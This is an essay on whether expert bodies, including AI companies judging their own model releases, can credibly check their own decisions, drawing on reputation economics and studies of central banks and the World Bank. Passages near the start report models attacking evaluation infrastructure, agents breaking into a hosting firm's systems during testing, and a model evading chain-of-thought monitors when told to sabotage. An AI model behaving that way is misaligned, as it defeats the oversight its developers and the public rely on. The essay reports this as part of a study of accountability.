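# Can an expert body credibly check its own decisions?

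## Deciding, justifying, checking and clearing

An expert body is an institution whose authority rests on specialist judgment, such as a drug regulator, a central bank, a laboratory's safety team or a group that evaluates technical systems. Outsiders defer to it because they cannot easily do its work themselves, and for the same reason they often depend on it to tell them whether its past decisions were right. But when it reports an error in its own work, it gives people a reason to defer to it less. Companies that build advanced AI face the same problem whenever they judge for themselves whether a new model is safe enough to release.

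OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made a judgment of this kind in September 2026. It announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. This meant that, with the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. No earlier OpenAI model had received that rating. The company also said it believed Astra's safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release, and it released the model two days later.

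A release like this can involve four separate tasks: deciding that the model may be released, justifying that decision, checking the decision or its justification, and clearing it. The justification is the decider's own case that the decision is sound. Clearance, if required, is a ruling by a body other than the decider, with the power to refuse.

### The four roles in the Astra release

The decision belonged to OpenAI's leadership. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the rules OpenAI wrote for itself, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. Leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the result. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group's advice can range from approving deployment to asking for more evaluation or stronger protections.

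OpenAI published test results as its justification. In a set of cyber "jailbreak" tests, which are attempts to get a model past its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. The company also built a decoy test after its agents broke into the systems of the AI hosting firm Hugging Face during an evaluation in the summer of 2026. The test gave a model very hard tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving them. Sol, running without its production safeguards, attacked the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, added a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

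Most of these figures compare Astra with Sol, and they are good evidence that Astra behaves better than the older model. But the framework requires the remaining risk to be small enough, and a model can improve a great deal on its predecessor while still falling short of what its greater capability requires. Readers have to judge for themselves whether the improvement is sufficient. OpenAI comes close to conceding this in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which describes a safety case, the fullest form of justification, as a comprehensive and structured argument from evidence about risk, and treats it as an aspiration for AI. Anthropic, a competitor, also writes up its own case. Its *Risk Report* evaluates how far the company's systems pose catastrophic risks, and in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* the company says it aims to have independent outsiders review such reports.

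OpenAI's own staff did most of the checking of Astra. Outside testers took part in red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses, but they tested only parts of the case. Under the framework, it was the Safety Advisory Group's job to judge whether the parts added up to an acceptable risk. In its two announcements, OpenAI names no outside reviewer of that conclusion and no outside body whose permission it needed.

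Two months earlier, GPT-5.6 had gone through something closer to a clearance. OpenAI first limited the model to about 20 vetted partners while the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the US Department of Commerce, examined it, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing one unnamed source, reported that the administration then approved a broad launch. Reuters said in *OpenAI gets US approval for broad GPT-5.6 rollout, Axios reports* (2026) that it could not immediately verify the report. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that the company had made "many changes" after its exchanges with officials, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). If so, the government did more than approve a finished product. However, Altman did not have to say how much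 the changes mattered, and a company that has just received permission has reason to speak well of the officials who gave it.

### What goes missing when roles merge

It makes sense for the people who made a decision to justify it, because they know their reasons and an outsider would have to guess. But the document they produce is advocacy, since its author chooses the tests, the comparisons and the order in which to present them.

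People miss more when they check a justification they wrote themselves. They can test the stated claims, but they are poorly placed to notice what they left out, because an assumption that seemed too obvious to write down still seems obvious when they check.

If the decider does the checking, the person who would have to report an error is also the one it would embarrass. The decider also chooses which question the check answers. Anthropic's model Fable 5 is an example. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* (2026), the US government restricted the model shortly after its release in June 2026 because of a jailbreak that bore on cybersecurity, and lifted the restrictions on 30 June. In July, Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for a later model that it had assessed Fable 5 as posing "very low alignment risk". Both judgments can be right, because a jailbreak lets a user misuse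 a model, whereas alignment risk concerns harmful things the model might do without anyone asking. But someone who read only the company's alignment assessment would have learned nothing about the weakness that worried the government.

A body adds nothing by clearing its own decision, since it can always permit what it has already decided to do. Law has an old rule against judging one's own case. The remaining combination, an outside body that both checks and clears, is common, but its drawback appears later. An agency that clears a model has made its own decision. If the model later does harm, the agency must answer for clearing it, and when it re-examines the model it is partly examining itself. According to press accounts, the Department of Commerce both tested and approved GPT-5.6, so it would be in that position if the model went badly wrong.

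### Reputation and other stakes

A body's reputational stake is the standing it would lose if one of its decisions turned out to be wrong. This stake is easy to confuse with other interests because they often occur together. OpenAI earns money when people pay for Astra, and it would have this financial stake even if nobody could learn who had approved the release. A safety engineer whose promotion depends on a smooth launch has a career stake, which belongs to the engineer rather than the company. A reviewer who eats lunch with the launch team, or will need its help next month, has a relational stake.

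Having someone else pay the reviewer can remove a financial stake, secure employment can remove most of a career stake, and a reviewer who doesn't know the staff has few relational stakes. None of these measures removes the reputational stake. A salaried official with tenure and no friends at the agency still has something to lose when a ruling that bears the agency's name proves mistaken.

Proposals for auditing AI companies deal mostly with stakes other than an auditor's attachment to its own earlier opinions. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework". They would have auditors disclose financial relationships and would impose cooling-off periods on people who move between the industry and audit firms, in either direction. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that a company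 cannot shop for a favourable auditor. None of these measures addresses the auditor's attachment to its earlier opinions. Their proposal that audit findings lapse automatically once their key assumptions no longer hold comes closer, because an auditor could then drop an old opinion without admitting a mistake, at least where the facts had changed. An auditor whose opinion was wrong from the start would still have a stake in defending it.

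### The self-review threat and the distance of the checker

Accountants call part of this problem a "self-review threat", the risk that an accountant will not properly evaluate earlier work or judgments, their own or those of someone else in the firm, that their current task relies on. The usual example is an auditor who must audit accounts they helped the client to prepare. The threat exists whether or not the accountant is biased. ICAEW's *Code of Ethics*, which binds chartered accountants in England and Wales, requires members to identify such threats, evaluate them and address any that are not at an acceptable level. In doing so, members must consider how a reasonable and informed third party would see the situation.

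*Objectivity of Engagement Quality Reviewer and Other Appropriate Reviewers*, a professional pronouncement on people who check other accountants' work, considers an accountant who reviews past work and discovers a significant error by a member of the same firm. It lists this as a self-interest threat rather than a self-review threat. The placement makes sense because the self-review threat is mainly that a reviewer will miss the error, since someone who once found a line of reasoning persuasive will probably find it persuasive again. An accountant who has already found the error must decide whether to report it, and self-interest, including concern for reputation, can influence that decision. An institution can fail to notice an error or fail to report it, and an outsider who reads "no error found" cannot tell which failure, if either, has occurred.

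Putting distance between the decider and the checker helps with both, but not equally. People who recheck their own decisions know all the facts, but they also have the most at stake. A colleague brings a fresh view, but usually has the same employer, similar training and a working relationship to protect.

Another department may have its own managers and its own line to the board, which reduces the career and relational stakes. The reputational stake hardly shrinks, because the public sees both departments as one organisation. Leadership can also reorganise a department if it dislikes the findings or no longer thinks it needs the department. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says that the team remains.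 Whoever is right, an outsider who wanted to give weight to the team's checks would first have had to find out whether the team still existed.

An outside body is separate from the decider but may know far less. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, and at the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. They place the best current practice at the lowest level. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and they consider the top two levels infeasible for now. Access can improve. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, since the Astra release, OpenAI has signed agreements for four outside evaluators to work with its internal models and records.

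### How much a pass or a fail should count

The credibility of a check is how far a pass or a fail from the checker should change an informed outsider's belief that the decision is sound. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns this into a calculation. Let *p* be the outsider's belief, before the check, that the decision is sound. Let *a* be the share of sound decisions that the checker passes, and *b* the share of unsound decisions that it passes. Then:

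P(sound, given a pass) = *pa* / [*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*]

P(unsound, given a fail) = (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*) / [(1 − *p*)(1 − *b*) + *p*(1 − *a*)]

The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from any measurement. Let *p* be 0.80. An independent checker passes 95% of sound decisions and 20% of unsound ones. A self-checker passes 99% of sound decisions and 80% of unsound ones. Over 1,000 decisions, 800 of them sound, the results are these:

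| | Independent checker | Self-checker |
|---|---|---|
| Sound decisions passed | 760 | 792 |
| Unsound decisions passed | 40 | 160 |
| Chance that a passed decision is sound | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Sound decisions failed | 40 | 8 |
| Unsound decisions failed | 160 | 40 |
| Chance that a failed decision is unsound | 0.80 | 0.83 |

A pass from the self-checker raises the outsider's confidence that a decision is correct only from 0.80 to about 0.83, because the self-checker passes 952 of every 1,000 decisions, including most of the wrong ones. A fail raises the outsider's estimate of the probability of error from 0.20 to about 0.83, slightly above the 0.80 that follows a fail from the independent checker. A body that dislikes admitting error will very rarely admit to one it has not made, so outsiders should give its admissions much more weight than its passes. Admissions will be few, however, because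 this self-checker reports 40 of the 200 errors, while the independent checker reports 160.

The result depends on the assumption that the self-checker fails only 1% of its sound decisions. If it failed 5% of them, as the independent checker does, a failing verdict would mean only a 0.50 chance that the decision was wrong. Institutions sometimes have reasons to disown a sound decision, for instance when new leaders want to distance themselves from their predecessors.

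The *Safety overview*, part of OpenAI's case for Astra, makes a weighty admission that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and can sometimes evade those monitors when testers ask it to carry out sabotage. Outsiders have good reason to believe this because it reflects badly on the product. Still, it concerns one safeguard in an assessment that Astra passed overall, and admitting a modest flaw can make the rest of a document more persuasive. OpenAI also notes that the finding rests largely on tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring.

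Distance matters only through its effect on *a* and *b*. An outside checker who trusts the company too much, and so passes half of all unsound decisions, would raise belief to only 0.88. A candid insider who used superior knowledge to pass 99% of sound decisions and 5% of unsound ones would raise it to 0.99, well above the independent checker in the table. The objection to self-review is therefore that *b* is large when a body's own reputation is at stake. The 80% in the example includes both errors the checker missed and errors it noticed but didn't report.

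## Why a body with a reputation at stake may not report its own errors

Economists have built several models of how people with a reputation to protect make choices such as whether to keep quiet about a known error. In most of these models, people sometimes hide or ignore what they know. The direction of the bias differs between models, though, and in some of them experts overturn earlier decisions too often.

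### When admitting an error is the cheaper choice

The basic calculation is short. The version here is only an illustration and comes from none of the published work. Suppose an expert body has made a decision and now believes with probability *q* that it was wrong. If the body admits an error, it loses standing worth *R*. If it stays silent and the decision was right, it loses nothing. If it stays silent and the decision was wrong, someone else finds the error with probability *e*, the exposure probability. The body then loses *R* for the error and a further *L* for having kept quiet. Silence therefore costs *qe*(*R* + *L*) on average, and a body that cares only about its standing admits the error when

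*q* > *R* / [*e*(*R* + *L*)]

Let *R* be 1 and *L* be 3, so that exposure costs four times as much as an admission.

| Exposure probability *e* | The body admits an error if *q* exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25, so it never admits |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.28 |

If the probability of exposure, *e*, is 0.2, the body stays silent even when it is certain that it was wrong, because it loses 0.8 on average by staying silent and 1 by admitting the error. With these values of *R* and *L*, no evidence will lead it to admit an error unless *e* is above 0.25.

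Outsiders can raise *e*, for instance by re-checking a random sample of decisions. They can also punish concealment more harshly, which raises *L*, or treat admissions more gently, which lowers *R*. But gentler treatment gives the body less reason to avoid errors. Suppose that *e* is 0.5 and that outsiders halve the body's loss from an admission to 0.5, while its loss from exposure stays at 4. The body now admits errors when *q* exceeds 0.25 instead of 0.50, but it loses only 0.5 instead of 1 from an error it is sure about.

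The body can also choose whether to look for errors. Suppose outsiders add the penalty *L* only if the body knew about the error. The body then loses *eR* on average from an error it never noticed. If it did notice the error, it loses *R* by reporting it and *e*(*R* + *L*) on average by staying silent, and both are larger than *eR* unless exposure is certain. A body that cared only about its standing would therefore rather not know about its errors. The economist Swank reached a related result for a policy maker who must convince voters that he can tell good policies from bad. He ignores important sources of information, and he prefers a secret procedure because open disputes with experts would damage his reputation.

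### Too few reversals, or too many

The illustration simply assumes that admitting an error harms whoever admits it. The reason is less obvious, since a sensible person sometimes changes course when circumstances change. In the published models, the harm comes from what an audience can infer about the decision-maker's ability.

*Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (Prendergast and Stole, 1996) describes a manager who invests in a project over time and wants to look like a fast learner. At first the manager overreacts to private information, because someone with good information would react strongly. Later the manager becomes too conservative and won't change the investment when new information arrives. A fast learner would have got most things right early on, so a large correction late in the project suggests that the earlier choices rested on poor information. This result does not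 depend on how steeply the manager's rewards rise with reputation. Prendergast and Stole relate it to psychological research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs clash with what they have done. Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a manager who defends an old decision still believes in it or is protecting a reputation.

If this is right, admitting an error should become harder as a decision ages. But the argument depends on able people having good information from the start. If their information improved faster than other people's, changing their minds could be a sign of ability.

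Halac and Kremer, in *Experimenting with Career Concerns*, studied managers who learn privately how a project is going and delay quitting because acknowledging failure would hurt their reputation. For example, a banker may roll over a bad loan. When managers learn from bad news, such as a default, this distortion tends to be greater for projects with higher expected quality. This is a problem for self-review, because outsiders have the least reason to reopen decisions that looked strongest at the outset. The results are different when managers learn from good news.

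Levy (2005), in *Careerist judges and the appeals process*, found a bias in the opposite direction. In the model, a judge has to rule for one of two sides. Earlier rulings by other courts favour one side, and the judge also has a private reading of the law, which is more accurate the abler she is. If the losing side appeals, a higher court discovers the right answer. Otherwise, the people who decide on promotions don't learn whether the judge was right. Able judges rely on their own reading and weaker judges lean on precedent, so departing from precedent looks like a sign of ability, and judges do it too often.

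In the model, a judge's ability is the probability that her own reading is right, and judges are spread evenly from 0.5 (a coin toss) to 1 (always right). Any judge with an ability above 0.625 departs from the precedents when her own reading disagrees with them, however reliable they are. Suppose the precedents are right 90% of the time and a judge's own reading is right 70% of the time. When the two conflict, Bayes' rule gives a probability of about 0.79 that the precedents are right, but the judge rules against them anyway. Fear of reversal restrains only the least able judges, who know that an appeal would probably show them to be wrong.

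The two biases are compatible because the judge is contradicting predecessors, which can look independent. The manager would be contradicting himself, and unless the facts have changed, that would show that at least one of his judgments was poor.

After the people who made a decision have left, the public may still see it as the institution's decision. New leaders may then want to disown it, while the remaining staff who worked on it want to defend it, whether or not it was sound. An outsider should therefore give more weight to an admission of error from the people who made the decision than to one from new leaders.

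### A reviewer who only wants to look accurate

A reviewer who had no part in the original decision can still have a reason to misreport. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, modelled an expert whose only aim is to seem well informed. The expert receives private evidence about the truth and reports to an evaluator, who later learns the truth and judges the expert by comparing it with the report. They proved that, except for some specially balanced kinds of evidence, full honesty cannot be an equilibrium, because the expert would want to misreport if the evaluator took every report at face value. In their main examples, experts shade their reports towards what everyone already expected, because an extreme report looks more like the product of bad evidence.

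The simplest version of the model, with two possible truths and two possible reports, fits a review well. Suppose outsiders believe with probability 0.90 that a decision is sound, and a reviewer's evidence points the right way 80% of the time. If the evidence points to an error, the probability of an error rises from 0.10 to about 0.31. Outsiders would like to know that, but the decision is still more likely to be sound than not, so a reviewer who wants to turn out right reports that it is sound. With evidence of this quality, honest reporting is possible only if the initial probability lies between 0.20 and 0.80. Reviewers are therefore most likely to leave warning signs unreported when a decision, or the body that made it, is already well regarded.

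Outside reviewers also face this pressure, since they too want to look accurate. Adding reviewers doesn't remove it if their evidence is independent and each cares about reputation as a single expert would. Asking for an estimate instead of a verdict can produce the opposite error. Ottaviani and Sørensen found that experts who know their own ability exaggerate if the evaluator takes their stated beliefs to be sincere, because more able experts tend to hold more extreme beliefs.

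People are more honest than the theory predicts, at least in the laboratory. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani found that a large share of reports were truthful even when honesty was not the most profitable choice. Evaluators also overreacted to accuracy, treating an accurate report as though it must have been truthful, which reduced the incentive to misreport. Reporters were more truthful when there was more uncertainty, which supports the theory's account of when the pressure to misreport is strongest.

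### Errors and disagreements that stay hidden

Some kinds of error may be more likely to be exposed than others. Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, modelled a regulator who must choose between a tough and a generous decision, such as whether to open a review that could cut an electricity company's prices. The right choice depends on the company's costs, which only the company knows for certain. The regulator has imperfect evidence about those costs and wants to choose correctly, but also cares what professional peers or future employers think.

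The company threatens to complain in public, or "squawk", if the regulator is wrongly tough, but says nothing if the regulator is wrongly generous. Able regulators follow their evidence and welcome the chance to prove themselves. Less able regulators are sometimes generous even when their evidence calls for toughness, because a generous mistake stays hidden. They can't always do this, because any tough decision would then mark a regulator as able, and less able regulators would want to make tough decisions too.

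The bias appears only when the regulator cares enough about its reputation relative to the satisfaction of choosing correctly. It also requires that people learn about one kind of mistake but not the other. Being generous would not protect a weak regulator if nobody ever learned which decisions were mistaken, and neither decision would be safe if everyone learned about mistakes of both kinds.

Leaver tested the idea on US state commissions that regulate electricity companies. Commissioners with longer terms should worry less about their next job and so be readier to open reviews when costs are falling. A rival theory, that companies win regulators over with bribes or favours, predicts the reverse, because longer terms give corrupt relationships time to develop. The data went against the rival theory. Lengthening terms from five to six years was associated with a rise of about 12 percentage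 points in the probability of a review where operating expenses were lowest, and no rise where they were highest. An extra year was also associated with savings of around $20 a year for the average household. In the published version, Leaver (2009) again rejected the rival theory. The evidence is indirect because she used term length as a proxy for concern about reputation. Commissions with long terms may also differ in ways that her statistical controls did not capture.

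An expert body can also hide disagreement among its members. *On Committees of Experts* (Visser and Swank, 2007) models a committee that decides on a project for the public. Its members care about the project and about seeming well informed, and they can share their private evidence before voting. Able experts tend to reach the same correct judgement, so open disagreement suggests that at least one member judged badly. The committee therefore presents a united front even when its members disagreed in private.

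Reputation also makes the unconventional decision more attractive to the committee. In the committee model, members abandon the expected course only when they strongly agree, so the decision itself suggests that they agreed and are competent. Ottaviani and Sørensen's experts instead lean towards the expected answer, because their answers will later be compared with the truth and errors will count against them.

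When a body reviewing its own decisions presents a united front, outsiders lose one of the few clues they could use. A published dissent would tell them which decision to re-examine and which part of the reasoning to question. Requiring openness may only move the argument into private. In *How committees of experts interact with the outside world*, Swank, Swank and Visser (2007) predicted that a committee forced to publish transcripts would hold private meetings beforehand, and they examined the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, as a real case. *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006) examines another, a group of scientists who had to settle the maximum acceptable dose of radiation, and describes how concerns about credibility and authority affected the way the group weighed consensus against an accurate account of its differences.

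The experimental evidence for united fronts is weaker. Committees in the laboratory took some of the opportunities to improve their standing, but fewer than theory predicts (Renes and Visser 2024, *Strategic Expert Committees and the Markets That Assess Them*). An earlier version of the paper reported only limited evidence that members consciously formed a united front (Renes and Visser 2018). Evaluators learned considerably more about members' abilities when they saw the committee's statements as well as its decisions, so published reasons can be informative even when the committee has an image to protect.

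### Carpenter's theory of agencies and their audiences

In these models one evaluator, or one market, forms a single opinion, but real agencies answer to many groups. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, whose *Reputation and Power* is about the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), treats an agency's reputation as something it builds before several audiences. *Reputation‐Sourced Authority and the Prospect of Unchecked Bureaucratic Power* (Bertelli and Busuioc, 2020) lists politicians, professional associations, industry and the media among these audiences. Each sees only part of what the agency does, and they may want different things from it, so some ambiguity about its record helps the agency keep them all content.

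An agency with enough support can gain more freedom than its legal powers alone would give it. Politicians defer to it if a fight would mean losing benefits that the public values, or if its supporters can make resistance politically damaging. In the early twentieth century, the US Post Office had such broad support across party lines that national politicians could not break up the coalition behind it.

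An admission of error is harder to judge here because the harm to an agency's reputation depends on who hears it. Scientists may respect an agency for correcting a mistake, while the same correction alarms patients and gives hostile legislators material for a hearing. Carpenter argues that concern for reputation makes agency decisions hard to reverse, and so makes an agency less likely to police its own errors. John Ferejohn, whose comments on Carpenter's work Bertelli and Busuioc quote, makes the point about drugs. The FDA demands exacting and costly procedures before it lets a company market a new drug, but it has been very reluctant to use what doctors learn afterwards as grounds for withdrawing one. Its internal routines also make a catastrophe hard to recognise.

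Bertelli and Busuioc add that a strong reputation weakens outside oversight. Legislators tend to investigate when voters or interest groups complain, and they gain little, and may even suffer, by attacking an agency that those people admire. With fewer investigations, a gap between the agency's image and its actual ability can last longer. Susan Moffitt's research on the FDA's public advisory committees gives an example. The committees review the riskiest drugs, which are more likely to run into safety problems later, yet the agency is less likely to face a congressional hearing when it has consulted them publicly.

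Britain's Financial Services Authority is a clearer example. Before the financial crisis, the government, the industry and foreign regulators held it in high regard, and other countries copied its approach. The crisis showed that it had badly underestimated the risks banks were taking, and the government later abolished it.

In the threshold model, doubling both *R* and *L* leaves the threshold unchanged, because a greater reputation increases the harm from exposure along with the harm from an admission. A large reputation therefore does not by itself make silence the better choice. The danger that Bertelli and Busuioc describe is a fall in *e*. If admiration leads overseers to look less often, and *e* falls from 0.5 to 0.2, a body that would have admitted any error it thought more likely than not will now admit none. Their article is an essay on democratic accountability that uses cases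 to show that this can happen, but it does not measure how often. They also accept that agencies with strong reputations have often produced good policy.

### Why the same stake can make a body careful

The risk of losing standing over a bad decision may help explain the strong reputations, because it gives a body a reason to hire better people, run more tests and listen to objections before it decides. Leaver quotes a manager in Britain's National Health Service who had "no intentions of falling over and making a mistake" that someone could criticise. Schofield, who interviewed the manager, concluded that the public had reason to be grateful for such attitudes. On this view, removing the reputational stake would be foolish, because a body with nothing to lose could admit its errors freely but would have less reason to prevent them.

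Formal work supports the argument. Shavell, in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, argued that the right to appeal improves decisions because adjudicators who stray too far from what society wants risk reversal. If they can foresee an appeal, they will decide well enough to prevent it, and society gets the benefit without the expense of the appeal. Visser, Swank and Suurmond (2004) modelled agents who can work to learn whether a project is worthwhile, though effort makes only the able ones better informed. Concern for reputation is good for society when agents don't know how able they are, and may still be good when they do. If they do know, less able agents make poor, unconventional choices to imitate able ones, but able agents work harder to avoid being mistaken for them.

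Committee members can discipline one another even if the public never learns the truth. Swank and Visser (2018), in *Committees As Active Audiences*, studied committees in which nobody finds out who was right, even after the decision. Members still form opinions of one another when they compare their information, so a member who wants colleagues' respect has a strong reason to arrive well informed.

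A body that cares about its reputation can decide carefully and still stay silent about its errors. Suppose this concern raises the share of sound decisions from 80% to 90% for the self-checker in the earlier numerical example, which passed 99% of sound decisions and 80% of unsound ones. An outsider who knows this would put the probability that a decision is sound at 0.90 before the check and at about 0.92 after a pass. The argument that reputation disciplines a body is therefore a reason to trust its decisions, but gives almost no support to its checks.

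Which effect is stronger depends partly on whether people are trying to hide mistakes or show off their ability. When only some mistakes come to light, people are drawn to the action less likely to reveal one. Leaver's weaker regulators already choose that action too often, so exposing every mistake removes the bias. Levy's judges, by contrast, depart from precedent too often, even though doing so is more likely to reveal a mistake. When their evaluators can discover the right answer in every case, without waiting for an appeal, departing from precedent no longer carries that extra risk, and judges do it even more. A body that keeps quiet about its own errors is hiding them, so fuller exposure should help, though it may do less good where new leaders want to make a name by overturning their predecessors' work.

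Reputation is more likely to do harm when even good conduct looks suspicious. Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2004), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, identified two central conditions. Clients must be free to stay away from the expert, and everything the expert could do to attract them must carry some chance of looking like the work of a bad expert. Customers might suspect even an honest mechanic who recommends an expensive repair, so the mechanic could start to avoid repairs that cars need. An expert body faces similar pressure not to report its errors if its audience reads every admission as a sign of incompetence and can turn to someone else.

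It also takes a lower probability of exposure, *e*, to make the body careful than to make it candid. With *R* at 1 and *L* at 3, once *e* passes 0.25 the body will admit an error it is certain about rather than risk discovery, so it loses 1 however high *e* goes. It therefore has as much reason to avoid such errors when *e* is 0.3 as when it is 0.9. But at 0.3 it will report a suspected error only if it is more than 83% sure, compared with 28% at 0.9.

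## What happens when institutions review their own decisions

Institutions rarely record the errors they notice but keep quiet about. Researchers therefore compare an institution's judgment of its own work with an outsider's judgment of the same work, or ask experts to decide an old case again and see whether their answer changes. Neither method shows motives directly. When insiders and outsiders disagree, the comparison also doesn't show who is right, since the insiders may know more.

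### Central banks and bond-buying

After the 2008 financial crisis, central banks in the United States, Britain and the euro area bought large amounts of bonds, a policy known as quantitative easing (QE). Its effect on the economy is hard to measure because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Much of the research comes from the central banks' own economists.

Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues (2021), in *Fifty shades of QE*, compared that research with the work of academics. They collected 54 studies of how QE affected output or prices in the three economies. Two pairs of economists reviewed every study separately and then settled their differences. For each study, they recorded the main estimate of the percentage by which QE raised output or prices above the level expected without it.

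| | At least one central bank author | No central bank author |
|---|---|---|
| Mean peak effect on output | 1.75% | 1.00% |
| Median peak effect on output | 1.53% | 1.00% |
| Mean peak effect on prices | 1.79% | 0.54% |
| Median peak effect on prices | 1.17% | 0.40% |
| Studies finding a statistically significant effect on output | 100% | 50% |
| Studies finding a statistically significant effect on prices | 89% | 75% |

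The gap remained when Fabo and colleagues adjusted for the size of the bond-buying programme, so it was not due to central bankers studying bigger programmes. It also remained when they adjusted for the type of economic model, and it was much the same among published papers alone. Central bankers also described their results in more positive language, although the evidence for this was weaker after adjusting for the size of the effects on prices.

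If every central bank paper reports a significant effect on output, one more such report should barely change an outsider's mind. The reports could still be right. If QE reliably raises output, a competent researcher with good data would find an effect every time, and the academics who found none may have used methods too weak to detect it. Fabo and colleagues say they cannot tell whose findings are closer to the truth.

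The size of the gap is in dispute. Weale and Wieladek (2023), in *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited*, pointed out that ordinary regression gives heavy weight to extreme values, and that the extreme values here came from papers with many central bank authors. They repeated the analysis with two methods that limit the influence of these values. For a programme worth 1% of GDP, the simplest estimate of the gap in peak output effects fell from 0.164 percentage points to 0.062 with one method and 0.018 with the other. Across output and inflation, only one of the 24 estimates from these methods was statistically significant at the 5% level. They accepted the findings about language and careers.

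Fabo, Jancokova and colleagues (2023), in a reply also titled *Fifty Shades of QE*, saw no reason to play down the extreme papers. The five with the largest peak effects on output had all appeared in academic journals and averaged well over 200 citations, and central bankers had used such papers in public speeches. The researchers also compared the two groups at 152 points across the range of estimates, from the lowest to the highest. Central bankers reported larger effects at 151 of them, but most of the differences were not statistically significant. All 151 results come from the same few dozen studies, so they are not separate confirmations.

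Citations are evidence of a paper's influence, which is a reason to care whether it is biased, but they are not evidence that its estimate is right. The reply's stronger point is that all ten papers with the largest peak effects on output had a central bank author. The averages in the original study imply that such papers supplied roughly three-quarters of the output estimates. If affiliation made no difference, there would be about a 6% chance that all ten had a central bank author. Central bank research therefore probably contains more of the very large estimates, but the difference between a typical central bank paper and a typical academic one is smaller and much less certain.

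Both teams were reviewing work of their own. Weale and Wieladek disclosed that they had written one of the five extreme papers while at the Bank of England, and Fabo and colleagues were defending their earlier findings.

Academic research is not a neutral benchmark either. Journals prefer striking results, and *An Analysis of Monetary Policy Evidence and Theory through Meta-Analyses* (2025) describes how badly this preference can distort research. It draws on Enzinger and colleagues, who examined 409 studies of conventional policy and found a suspicious cluster of results just past the threshold for statistical significance. But this preference should push academics towards larger effects too, so it is a poor explanation for why they report smaller ones.

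### Promotions, managers and the Bundesbank

Fabo and colleagues looked for a motive by following the careers of central bank authors. They had usable records for 27 people, some with more than one paper, giving 33 cases. Nineteen cases ended in a promotion and four in a demotion. Authors who reported larger effects on output did better afterwards. An estimate one standard deviation larger went with an improvement of about 0.6 of a rank, a little more than half the step from Economist to Senior Economist.

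The result is fragile. It disappeared when the researchers included authors with no recorded job change, though they attribute this partly to out-of-date online CVs. Estimates of the effect on inflation were not significantly linked to careers. The result also doesn't establish a cause, because an economist who believes in the bank's policy may work harder for the bank and be promoted for that.

Managers have opportunities to influence research. Of the 24 central banks that answered a survey by Fabo and colleagues, 38% said management reviewed every paper before release, and a third said the bank's board at least sometimes had to approve publication. Much of this involvement may simply improve the papers. The survey also covered a different set of banks from the one whose staff wrote most of the QE studies.

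Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, offers a sharper test because its leaders publicly opposed QE. Papers with Bundesbank authors put the peak effect on output 0.88 percentage points below the academic average, while papers from other euro-area central banks put it 0.44 points above. If staff were loyal to central banking in general, Bundesbank researchers should have reported effects as large as those reported by other central banks, but their estimates were closer to their own leaders' view. However, only two Bundesbank papers in the sample estimated the effect on output, so one unusual paper could have produced most of the difference.

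These findings concern careers and managers more than the bank's reputation. Economists who wanted to protect their own institution's reputation should be more generous about its programme than about another country's. Fabo and colleagues tested this by comparing estimates for different countries within the same paper, and found no support for it. Few papers cover more than one country, so the test could easily have missed a real effect. It is still the closest the study comes to isolating the effect of reputation, and the researchers say they have "no evidence" on how much reputation contributes. They also mention that people who believe in economic intervention may be more likely to join a central bank, which could help explain the findings without any bad incentives.

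### The World Bank's two sets of ratings

In the QE studies, insiders and outsiders chose their own questions and methods. At the World Bank, which lends to governments for development projects, two parties rate the same project on the same scale. When a project closes, Bank staff write a self-evaluation and rate the outcome on a six-point scale from highly unsatisfactory to highly satisfactory. The Independent Evaluation Group, which belongs to the World Bank Group but reports to its board instead of its management, then reviews the self-evaluation and gives its own rating. It does this for every project, and completed 307 reviews in the 2025 financial year.

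The evaluators lower ratings more often than they raise them, as one would expect if staff are generous to their own projects. But the gap between staff and evaluator ratings is a poor measure of how generous staff are. The standard desk review relies largely on the evidence in the self-evaluation, so the reviewer may miss a failure that staff never recorded. Both ratings will then be too high, with no gap between them.

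For some projects the evaluators carry out a full assessment, and according to the Independent Evaluation Group's *World Bank Project Ratings*, the new rating replaces the one from the desk review. The evaluators don't choose these projects at random. In *What Influences World Bank Project Evaluations*, Kilby and Michaelowa found that the choice reflected bureaucratic interests but did not distort estimates of performance. They also tested the evaluators' ratings for political bias and found that, of the many geopolitical factors they examined, the only one that mattered was whether the borrowing country held a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. The evaluators' ratings are therefore a reasonable but imperfect yardstick.

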